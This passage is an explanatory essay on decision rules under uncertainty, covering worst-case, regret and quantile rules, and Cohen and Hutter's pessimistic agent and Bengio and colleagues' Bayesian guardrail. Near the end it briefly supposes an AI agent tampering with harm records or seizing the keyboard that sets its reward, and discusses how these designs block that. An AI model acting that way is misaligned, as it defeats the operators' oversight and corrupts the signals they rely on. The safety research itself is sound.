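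An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so a choice with a floor above 42.9 would average more than 42.9 under every weighting. No choice does so when v = 3/7, so 42.9 is the highest possible floor. By the minimax theorem, the highest floor equals the lowest "best average" whenever the list of hypotheses is finite and the agent may randomize. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, note that a least favourable prior exists under these conditions, and that the theorem fails without randomization. In this example, an agent that can't randomize has a floor of at most 20, while a Bayesian's best average never drops below 42.9.

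The worst-case choice is therefore a Bayesian choice under the least favourable prior, though not always the only one. At v = 3/7 a Bayesian is indifferent between A, B and any random mixture of them, but only the mixture with q = 2/7 has the highest floor. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* recommends first finding the least favourable distribution, then looking for a worst-case choice among the actions that are best against it, but warns that this may not settle the choice.

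These weights can be extreme. In the original table, an agent that picks Safe acts like a Bayesian who gives M3 a weight of at least 0.74, if M1 remains twice as probable as M2. The agent's actual weight for M3 was 0.1.

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Duanmu and colleagues repeat an example in which the agent names one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the true number is also on this list. The agent gains 1 if the true number is larger than its own, loses 1 if it is smaller, and gets nothing if they are equal. However the agent chooses, even at random, the true number could be smaller than almost anything it might name, so its floor is −1. But a Bayesian with any prior can name a number so small that, under that prior, the true one is almost certainly larger. Its average payoff is then close to 1, so no prior brings it down to the floor of −1. The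 theorem still holds under extra conditions, such as when the unknown quantity lies in a closed, bounded range and payoffs change continuously with it. Duanmu and colleagues prove that it holds in every case if priors may include infinitesimal probabilities.

### The axioms behind the worst case

A high floor may appeal to a cautious agent, but that does not show that its choices are coherent. Savage justified expected utility by deriving it from conditions on preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem does the same for the worst case over a credal set, and it keeps most of the usual conditions. The agent can rank any two acts, where an act assigns a payoff to each state of the world, and its rankings are transitive. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high overall. The theorem also requires a continuity condition and that the agent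 not be indifferent between all acts.

The theorem weakens one standard condition, independence. Suppose an agent prefers bet A to bet B, and a fair coin will decide whether it gets the bet it chose or a third bet, C. Independence requires the agent to still prefer choosing A to choosing B, whatever C is.

Ellsberg's urn shows how a worst-case agent violates this. With a prize of 6, red scored 2 and black scored 0. If the coin replaces the chosen bet with a bet on yellow half the time, the lowest expected payoff becomes 1 for the red-and-yellow combination and 2 for the black-and-yellow one, so the agent's preference reverses. The yellow bet hedges a bet on black, because any urn that is bad for black is good for yellow, but it does not hedge a bet on red.

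Certainty-independence, the weaker condition, applies only when the third bet has the same payoff in every state. If the coin replaces the chosen bet with a sure 4 half the time, the scores are 3 for red and 2 for black, and red stays ahead. A sure payoff can't hedge anything, so the agent has no reason to switch. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, also argue that people are less likely to reverse their preferences when the mixture is with a sure payoff, because they can picture it more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary bet.

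The added condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent who is indifferent between two acts to regard a random mixture of them as at least as good as either. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 2 whatever the urn contains. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) describes this as a liking for smoother utility across states, and derives the same decision rule without building known probabilities, such as those of a fair coin, into the acts.

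The agent gives up the additivity of expected utility. It values a bet on black at 0 and a bet on yellow at 0, but the two together at 4. According to *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011), the set of distributions contains only one distribution exactly when an even mixture of two equally good acts is never better than either. The choice between the worst-case rule and expected utility therefore depends on whether hedging against unknown probabilities is a good reason to prefer an act.

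The axioms do not require extreme pessimism, because they do not require the set to contain every distribution that the evidence allows. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the set that describes the agent's information from the possibly smaller set over which the agent takes the minimum. Under some further axioms, the score has the epsilon-contamination form, with the centre of the information set as the prior and the worst case taken only over that set. In Ellsberg's urn the centre gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so black scores 2 − 2ε against 2 for red, and "red or yellow" scores 4 − 2ε against 4 for "black or yellow". Any ε above zero produces the common pattern of choices, so people who bet this way may be only slightly averse to ambiguity.

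Gilboa and Marinacci describe another way to arrive at the worst-case rule, starting with an agent that can't rank every pair of acts. In Truman Bewley's model, the agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the agent's set. Like the test of maximality, this can leave the agent with several acts to choose from. In 2010, Gilboa, Maccheroni and others gave axioms under which an agent that has to choose anyway completes its ranking by taking the worst case over the same set.

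### Pooling the beliefs of several people

Hypotheses often come from experts who disagree. If each expert has a single probability distribution, the usual method is to take a weighted average, called a linear opinion pool. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, explain that this method follows from unanimity. If the decision maker must rank one act at least as high as another whenever all the experts do, whatever utility function they share, then her distribution must be a weighted average of theirs. She can read each weight as the probability that the corresponding expert is right, which makes the pool an example of the mixture rule.

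A decision maker who takes the worst case over all the experts ignores how many of them hold each view. The range of probabilities for an event is 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1, or nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. Crès and colleagues propose taking the worst case over a set of weightings of the experts instead. Suppose the lone expert's weight can be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, and consider a bet that pays 100 if the event happens. The bet's lowest expected payoff is 31 when nine experts say 0.4, and 11.5 when nine say 0.1. Under the worst case over individual experts, it is 10 in both situations.

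The method also works when each expert has a set of distributions. The decision maker asks each expert for the lowest expected payoff of an act, averages the answers under every weighting she allows, and takes the lowest average. Crès and colleagues prove that this score equals the one from combining the experts' full sets, so the experts don't have to disclose their sets.

Unanimity alone does not lead to this rule. Suppose one expert thinks rain is at least as likely as not, another thinks it is at most as likely as not, and both judge acts by the worst case. A decision maker could settle on exactly 50 per cent without contradicting any preference the experts share. Crès and colleagues object that her confidence has no basis, since both experts are unsure and they disagree. They rule out her choice with a stronger condition, which says that if every expert values an act at least as highly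 as a given weighted average of that expert's values for some other acts, the decision maker must too. Hill (2018), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, reached the same rule with ordinary unanimity. He considered methods that apply to many different collections of expert opinions, and required the decision maker's value for an act to depend only on the experts' values for it.

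These results assume that everyone has the same utilities. Combining people's values as well as their probabilities is harder, and economists have proved several impossibility theorems about it since 1979. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) proves a positive result for a society that uses the worst-case rule and whose members are ordinary Bayesians. Two conditions similar to unanimity hold exactly when the society's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities and its set of distributions contains only weighted averages of theirs. The society's caution then reflects only disagreement among its members. For example, if their probabilities for an event run from 0.1 to 0.4, the society can't consider 0.5.

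### Bayesian objections and replies

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same payoff in some event, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) criticizes theories that relax this principle to accommodate Ellsberg's bets. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if yellow comes up. If it does not, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black, so under the principle someone who prefers red in one pair should also prefer it in the other.

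A defender can answer that the payoff on yellow changes how much the black bet depends on the unknown mixture, since black and yellow together have known odds. A critic can reply that only one ball will be drawn, so a prize on yellow doesn't help the agent if that ball is red. Both claims about the urn are true, but the two sides disagree about whether the agent should care how an act performs across the urn's possible compositions or only across colours.

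Al-Najjar and Weinstein test such choices with a criterion from Gilboa and Schmeidler's own later work. Under this criterion, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. Many of Ellsberg's respondents meet it, because they kept their answers after hearing the objection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think fewer would do so if they saw what the same preferences imply over time, such as paying attention to sunk costs or avoiding information.

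Another objection is that the weights behind a worst-case choice depend on the stakes, not the evidence. In the example with A and B, raising B's payoff under H2 from 60 to 160 moves the least favourable weight on H1 from 3/7 to 2/3, although the agent has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true. Bayesians want to keep beliefs separate from tastes, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein insist that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

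The objection is not decisive, because the agent's beliefs are the whole set of priors, not just the least favourable one, and that set stays the same when the payoffs change. The agent uses one prior to evaluate a bet on black and another to evaluate a bet on yellow, and does not have to believe either. A drawback of this reply is that no single assessment of the facts then explains all the agent's choices.

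The main counterargument is that the Bayesian's own weights are often arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites and gets 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. He may accept from Savage's axioms that he should adopt a probability, but they don't determine which one. Suppose the disease would lower his utility by 100 units, and insurance would remove this loss but lower his utility by 40 units. If he averages the five estimates, his expected loss without insurance is 36 units, so he declines it. If he uses the worst estimate, his expected loss is 53 units, so he buys it. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that when a probability is arbitrary, it is more rational to admit ignorance than to make weighty decisions as if one knew the number.

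Bayesians often reply that symmetry can supply the missing probability. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn can call each colour 50 per cent likely, or toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on, for a known 50 per cent chance of winning. Gilboa and Marinacci accept this for urns, but few practical questions are symmetrical. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance to at least 4 degrees of global warming can't, in general, also give 50 per cent to at least 5 degrees. They argue that in most real problems we know too much to treat the possibilities alike but too little to single out one distribution.

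In *Rejoinder*, a later reply to their critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The worst-case rule does not explain this either, because someone still has to decide which distributions belong in the set. If a sixth website put John's risk at 70 per cent, his average would rise only from 36 to about 42 per cent, but his worst case would rise from 53 to 70. He would want to know whether the sixth site is reliable before using either number.

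## How much can one bad hypothesis change the decision?

The worst-case agent picks Safe because of M3 alone, and would even if Bold's payoff under M1 were a million instead of 100. A single hypothesis can also reverse the choice of an agent that averages, but only if that hypothesis has enough weight or high enough stakes.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, calls it irrational to base a decision entirely on one possible event regardless of how unlikely it is. He imagines someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under the worst-case rule, the person stays in New York because the plane might crash, however safe flying is.

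As with Ellsberg's urn, the choice can change if the person takes the worst case over models instead of events. Suppose the poor job is worth 10, the good job in Chicago 100 and death −100,000. If the hypotheses are rival estimates of the crash risk, and the highest is 1 in 100,000, the lowest expected payoff of the Chicago job is about 99, so the person takes it. Even a very loose limit on a probability can be enough to change the choice. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines being offered a million pounds unless a discarded bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green, in which case you pay a penny. You refuse if you take the worst case over the bag's contents, but if you assume only that the probability of the tetrahedron is at most one half, your lowest expected gain is about £500,000 and you accept.

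### Adding a hypothesis to the list

Suppose the agent adds a fourth hypothesis, M4, and reduces the weights of the original three proportionally to make room for it. Under M4, the payoffs are −60 for Bold, −70 for Moderate and −80 for Safe. Each of these is now that action's lowest payoff, so the worst-case agent switches from Safe to Bold. Bold is 20 points better than Safe under M4 but 80 points worse under M3. The M3 difference no longer affects the choice because payoffs under M4 are lower.

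If M4 has a weight of 0.01, the averages are about 78, 53 and 29, and an agent that averages still picks Bold. This is an easy test because M4 favours Bold anyway. But the agent that switched to Moderate after a surprising observation would also keep its choice, with averages of about 21, 38 and 29.

If M5, under which every action scores −1,000, replaces M4, all three actions tie under the worst-case rule, which then gives no guidance. For the fishery manager, M5 might be that a disease kills all the fish whatever the quota. Under weighted averaging, giving M5 a weight of 0.01 reduces each action's average by 1 per cent and then by another 10 points, so the order stays the same.

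One remedy for ties is to compare the next-lowest payoffs, which leads the agent back to Safe. Harsanyi notes that the philosopher John Rawls favoured this method for comparing societies. It only works for exact ties, though. If Moderate's payoff under M5 were −999.99, that hundredth of a point would decide the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object to letting a tiny improvement in one scenario outweigh large improvements in most of the others.

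M5 also affects agents that are only partly cautious. With epsilon-contamination and ε = 0.5, the agent picked Moderate because half the weight could go to M3. If that half can go to M5 instead, it subtracts 500 points from every action's score, since no action can prevent the disaster in M5. The actions then differ only in their averages, so the agent picks Bold and loses its protection against the disaster in M3, which it could have avoided.

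### Small weights and enormous stakes

Suppose the fourth hypothesis is M6, which has a weight of 0.001. Under M6, Bold yields −100,000 and the other actions yield 30. Bold's average falls from 79 to about −21, so the averaging agent switches to Moderate. The worst-case agent picks Safe with or without M6.

In general, suppose action a has a higher average than action b, by a margin of G. A new hypothesis h with weight w reverses their order if

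w/(1 − w) × (U(b, h) − U(a, h)) > G

Bold leads Moderate by 24.5 without M6, but Moderate leads by 100,030 under M6, so giving M6 a weight of about 1 in 4,000 is enough to switch the choice to Moderate. If M6 had a weight of one in a million, Bold's loss under it would have to be about 24.5 million to have the same effect. Weights don't matter under the worst-case rule, where a new hypothesis lowers an action's score only if the action does worse under it than under all the others.

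Extreme promises affect the average as much as extreme threats. Under M7, which also has a weight of 0.001, Safe has a payoff of 100,000 and the other actions have a payoff of 30. Safe's average rises to about 130, and the averaging agent picks it. No action's lowest payoff changes, so promises of this kind don't affect the worst-case agent's choice.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on for 50,000 trades. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Someone who maximizes that number makes every trade and ends with less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

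A worst-case agent refuses the first trade because the new ticket might pay nothing. But if it lost its original ticket, it would be indifferent among all the others, even between the ticket for 10 years and the last one, because any of them might pay nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas show that methods other than averaging also face this difficulty. Any theory that ranks such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes recommends refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a possible gain to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same choice arises for losses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses "Fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently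 extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome, and that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme good is better than any given good outcome.

### What bounded payoffs change

If all payoffs must lie between −100 and 100, two payoffs can differ by at most 200, so a new hypothesis needs a weight of about 0.11 to overturn Bold's lead. These limits don't protect the worst-case agent, because M4's payoffs already fall within them and a disaster that lowers every action's payoff to −100 would still cause a tie.

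If an agent has infinitely many hypotheses, its expected utility may not exist unless its utility function is bounded. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, and the weights stay above some positive computable function, the expected utility of any untried action is undefined. The largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster with length than any computable function, so infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to offset their small weights. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms with absolute value at least 1 and does not converge.

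de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to whole policies, and suggests a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest solution. Another is a smaller set of hypotheses. Only the second could help a worst-case agent. Among all computable hypotheses there is always one in which an untried action turns out as badly as anything can, so all untried actions tie.

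Bounding rewards also doesn't protect an averaging agent from a badly chosen prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over all computable environments and receives rewards between 0 and 1. They construct a prior that gives most of its weight to a world in which any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, this world is indistinguishable from the ordinary mixture, so its relative weight never falls. If that weight is about 0.99, the expected reward from a departure is at most 0.0099, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. They also construct a prior under which every policy has the same value for an agent with a finite lifetime, though they acknowledge that this prior is unnatural.

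Bounds also have drawbacks. An agent whose concern stops growing at 1,000 deaths would prefer a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths to a 1.1 per cent chance of 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering become less bad as they accumulate. They add that if value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people here could depend on how much good exists in remote galaxies.

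### The scale of each hypothesis

When different people build the models, the payoffs may not be comparable. For example, one model might include a cost that the others omit. If a cost of 200 is subtracted from every payoff under M1, those payoffs become −100, −140 and −170. M1 is now the worst case for every action, so the worst-case agent picks Bold. The averages all fall by 120, so their order stays the same.

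Anderson and Zachary give the example of a planner deciding how much generating capacity Britain needs. In one of the planner's scenarios, homes may switch to hydrogen heating. Under the worst-case rule, the cost of hydrogen pipes and plants could determine how much capacity the planner chooses, even though that choice doesn't affect the cost.

In some problems the payoffs differ this much for good reason. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that earns less in any recession than in any boom. The worst-case rule then ignores the boom. They show that in such cases the axioms John Milnor used in 1954 to derive the rule also allow a rule that ignores the recession. The axioms imply the worst-case rule only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap.

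A mistake in units is more serious than a missing cost because it also affects the averages. If someone enters M3's payoffs in units a tenth the size, they become −500, 200 and 300. The averages are then 34, 72.5 and 57, and the lowest payoffs are −500, 55 and 30, so both agents switch to Moderate.

### Which hypotheses to list

Suppose the scientists combine M2 and M3 into one model with a weight of 0.4. Its expected payoffs are 47.5 for Bold, 46.25 for Moderate and 30 for Safe. Each is also the lowest payoff for that action in the new table, so the worst-case agent picks Bold instead of Safe. No fact or probability has changed, and the averages are the same as before. A worst-case agent therefore needs a reason for dividing the possibilities as it does.

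Listing the same hypothesis twice does not change the minimum, but it can mislead an agent that gives every hypothesis equal weight. With equal weights, Moderate has the highest average in the original table, at 45. If M1 appears twice, Bold has the highest, at 57.5. An agent with real weights avoids this by splitting M1's weight of 0.6 between the copies.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule without weights can be immune to duplicates and also meet four other plausible conditions. The worst-case rule fails one of these, dominance. With M5 on the list, it would rank an action no higher than Bold even if the action's outcome was 10 better under M1, M2 and M3 and the same under M5. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Schwarz replies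 that equal weights would still give bad advice. A raven can be non-black in more ways than it can be black, so equal weights might lead someone who had seen 1,000 black ravens to bet that the next would not be black.

Usually only a few hypotheses on a long list affect a worst-case choice. In a 2015 report examined by Anderson and Zachary, Britain's electricity system operator applied minimax regret to 19 scenarios and calculated that 47.8 gigawatts of capacity would be needed for the winter of 2019–20. The two most extreme scenarios alone gave the same figure. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine a decision with n continuous variables. The planners' choice of the two extreme scenarios could be as arbitrary as the probabilities they avoided choosing.

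Anderson and Zachary suggest requiring each extreme scenario to be no more probable than a related core scenario. If the agent assumes only that M3 is no more probable than M2, the lowest expected payoffs are 15 for Bold, 37.5 for Moderate and 30 for Safe, so it picks Moderate.

A hypothesis that does not affect one choice may still affect another. In *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2010) therefore define the relevant priors across all possible choices, as a set from which no part can be dropped without affecting some preference. M1 does not affect the choice of Safe, but it would determine the value of a bet that paid nothing under M1 and 50 otherwise.

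### Do regret and quantiles help?

Minimax regret removes anything that affects all actions equally under a hypothesis. A quantile rule ranks the hypotheses for each action as conditional value at risk does, but skips the worst 5 per cent of the weight instead of averaging over it, and uses the next payoff as the score. (Under conditional value at risk, M6 would still dominate Bold's score.) The table shows what the agent picks after each change to the original problem, with weights of 0.01 for M4 and M5 and 0.001 for M6 and M7:

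| Change | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bold | Safe | Moderate | Safe |
| Add M4 (all do badly, Bold least so) | Bold | Bold | Moderate | Safe |
| Add M5 (all pay −1,000) | Bold | Tie | Moderate | Safe |
| Add M6 (Bold pays −100,000) | Moderate | Safe | Moderate | Safe |
| Add M7 (Safe pays 100,000) | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Subtract 200 under M1 | Bold | Bold | Moderate | Bold |
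| Multiply M3's payoffs by 10 | Moderate | Moderate | Safe | Moderate |
| Combine M2 and M3 | Bold | Bold | Bold | Bold |

Regret deals well with M4, M5 and the missing cost, but not with M7, which would lead the agent to choose Safe even at a weight of one in a billion. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two worst-case rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three actions and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the payoff version and 0.329 under regret. Simple averaging would give 0.325, the lowest possible, so regret avoids most of the payoff version's extra cost.

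The main weakness of regret is still its dependence on rejected actions. Adding Reckless moved the agent from Moderate to Bold. Adding an action with payoffs of −50, −50 and 110 instead would move it to Safe. Anderson and Zachary prove that any action that is the sole best under some hypothesis can become the regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. A firm bidding for a contract could exploit this by submitting a proposal it does not expect to win. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median action instead of the best one, which would keep the agent at Moderate in both examples but does not remove the problem in general.

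*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) concludes that this dependence on the available actions is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret. The rule does satisfy a weaker axiom from *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), under which adding an action that isn't strictly best under any hypothesis can't change the choice among the others. This helps a planner who invites bids less than one who draws up the options alone, because bidders may submit options that are strictly best under some hypothesis.

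The quantile rule ignores all four added hypotheses because each has too little weight. It would ignore M6 even if Bold's loss were a thousand times larger. Bold's score can also change abruptly with a small change in a hypothesis's weight. If the agent skips 10 per cent of the weight, Bold scores 80 when M3's weight is 9 per cent and −50 when it is 11 per cent.

Skipping a share of the total weight is still better than dropping each improbable hypothesis separately. If the agent dropped every hypothesis with a weight below 0.05, it would keep M3, but it would drop all of three slightly different versions of M3 that each had a third of its weight. Beckstead and Thomas criticize rules that ignore improbable outcomes for the same reason. They describe a better version, in which the agent averages over the middle of the distribution and uses the extremes at both ends only to break ties. If the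 agent sets aside 5 per cent at each end, Bold scores about 85 with or without M6. Beckstead and Thomas reject this version too, because it makes the agent extremely timid about small changes in probability near the cutoff.

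## Can implausible hypotheses be left out safely?

When an agent takes the worst case across all its hypotheses, one with a weight of one in a million can determine the agent's choice. The agent can prevent this by dropping such improbable hypotheses first. Evidence then matters again, because it determines which hypotheses are probable enough to keep. But the agent may drop the true hypothesis, and the floor on its expected payoff would then no longer hold.

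### A cut-off on the payoff table

Let β (beta) be a share of the total weight. The agent ranks its hypotheses from most to least probable and adds them to a set, one at a time, until their combined weight exceeds β. It then applies the worst-case rule to that set. With the original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

| β | Hypotheses in the set | Lowest payoffs for Bold, Moderate and Safe | Choice |
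|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | M1 | 100, 60, 30 | Bold |
| From 0.6 to just under 0.9 | M1, M2 | 80, 55, 30 | Bold |
| 0.9 or more | M1, M2, M3 | −50, 20, 30 | Safe |

The choice jumps from Bold to Safe at 0.9. The compromise rules compared earlier, such as epsilon-contamination, all led to Moderate over some range of their parameters. This rule doesn't lead to Moderate for any β or weights, because M3 counts either in full or not at all. As with the quantile rule, a small change in M3's weight can cause the same jump.

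The cut-off also depends on how finely the modellers divide the hypotheses. Suppose they replace M1 with ten nearly identical versions weighted 0.06 each, and M2 with ten weighted 0.03 each. M3 is now the most probable single hypothesis, so the agent adds it first and picks Safe at every β.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build this kind of cut-off into an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its hypotheses are a countable list of world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a mentor, such as a human operator or a program already known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

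1. It updates the weights of the world models by Bayes' rule.
2. It adds models to a set, most probable first, until they hold more than β of the posterior weight.
3. It considers every policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in any situation, and finds the lowest expected future reward of each over the models in the set. It selects the policy for which this figure is highest. The figure for that policy is the agent's pessimistic value.
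4. It decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. It asks if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

For example, suppose the pessimistic value is 0.3, the mentor would earn 0.7 in the sampled world, and the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent asks the mentor when the margin is below 0.4, the difference between the two values, so it asks with probability 0.2.

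The agent needs the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. An untested action looks bad under at least one plausible model, so the agent avoids it and never finds out whether that model was wrong. It gets that evidence by watching the mentor instead of choosing the action itself. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a related system that learns by imitation and asks for help whenever its plausible models disagree about probabilities.

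Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Any model that keeps some posterior weight forever must converge to the true model's predictions about what the agent observes, so pessimism about those observations fades. If a plausible model kept predicting that the mentor would do better, the agent would keep asking and learn from the mentor's actions whether that was true. The proof does not establish how long this takes.

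The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as a new kind of accident. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

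1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world model, and c is a ratio that depends on the event.

The proof first shows that the true model's weight rarely falls far. Suppose M3 is true and has a weight of 0.1, so the inverse of its weight is 10. With probability 0.9, the agent makes the surprising observation from the first section, which raises M3's weight to 1/2 and lowers the inverse to 2. With probability 0.1, it sees the opposite, which M1 and M2 each gave a probability of 0.9. M3's weight then falls to 1/82 and the inverse rises to 82. The average inverse is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10, the same as before.

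A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value (Doob's inequality). So M3's weight has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, however long the agent runs.

The second step introduces a twin of the true model that is identical to it until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Both models give the same probability to everything the agent sees before the event, so nothing it sees before then can change c, the ratio of the twin's weight to the true model's. If the twin is in the agent's set, any policy that causes the event with its next action has a lowest value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any policy with a positive lowest value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

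The models outside the set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the twin stays in the set as long as its own weight is above 1 − β. Its weight is above 1 − β as long as the truth's weight is above (1 − β)/c. By Doob's inequality, the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to (1 − β)/c is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), which gives the bound.

The β required is very close to 1. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the twin starts with a weight of 0.00001. For 90 per cent assurance, 1 − β can be at most a tenth of that, so β must be at least 0.999999. At β = 0.99999 the bound is zero and gives no assurance. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take every action at first, which would raise the truth's weight before the agent takes over. If that weight rose to 0.5, a β of 0.99995 would be enough. Evidence can't raise c, however, because the twin predicts everything as well as the truth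 does.

One setting of β protects against many events at once. The argument fails only if the truth's weight falls too far, so the same 90 per cent covers every event whose c is at least 0.001. A program must also be able to recognize the event within limited computing resources, since otherwise the twin might not be on the agent's list.

A high β makes the agent slow to act on its own. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a post that introduces the paper, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting. He was unsure how useful it would be at the level of pessimism that safety requires. In the payoff table example, each observation that is nine times as probable under M1 and M2 as under M3 divides the odds of M3 by nine. One such observation removes M3 from the set at β = 0.95, but it takes two at 0.99 and six at 0.999999.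 Models whose predictions differ less would take more observations to separate, and the twins stay in the set as long as their events remain untried.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar mathematics for a guardrail that checks another system's proposed actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote may overrule that expert. The committee's highest estimate of harm, however, can't be lower than the estimate of the expert who is right.

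The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α (alpha) times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones. With the original weights, M2 stays if α is at most 1/3, and M3 stays if α is at most 0.1. Lowering α therefore makes the guardrail more cautious, whereas an agent of Cohen and Hutter's kind becomes more cautious as β increases.

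Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm for any action. For the same reason as before, with probability at least 1 − δ the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Its weight then stays above α, and the set includes every hypothesis with a weight of at least α, so the truth is always in the set.

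If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, 90 per cent assurance requires an α below 0.001. The guarantee for unprecedented events allowed the set to leave out only a millionth of the weight, because both the truth and its twin had to be in the set. The looser condition requires the hypotheses to predict harm explicitly. Developers therefore need data that are informative about harm, and the paper leaves open how to obtain them.

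A weaker version of the bound uses all the hypotheses. It multiplies each one's harm estimate by its posterior weight, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The result can exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. In the same example, a hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.5 and a harm estimate of 1 per cent gives a bound of at least 5.

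If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail needs no α. Once there are enough data, it can use the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm estimate, and that hypothesis's estimate will not be too low. The theorem does not specify how much data this requires.

If α is too high, taking the worst case over the set can be less cautious than averaging over all the hypotheses. Suppose Bold causes harm with a probability of 0.01 under M1, 0.02 under M2 and 0.9 under M3, and the guardrail blocks anything above 0.05. The weighted average is 0.102, so a guardrail that uses the average blocks Bold. At α = 0.2 the set leaves out M3, the highest remaining estimate is 0.02, and the guardrail allows Bold. For 90 per cent assurance that the set includes M3 if M3 is true, α would have to be below 0.01.

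A small α also helps when the data can't distinguish two hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues consider one hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records harm. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well and their relative weights stay the same. If the set contains both, the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, as long as tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis.

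Cohen and Hutter make a similar but informal argument about an agent that might seize the keyboard its operators use to enter its reward. In one plausible model, reward is whatever someone types, and in another, it is the operators' satisfaction. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operators would not be satisfied.

### The exploding bandit

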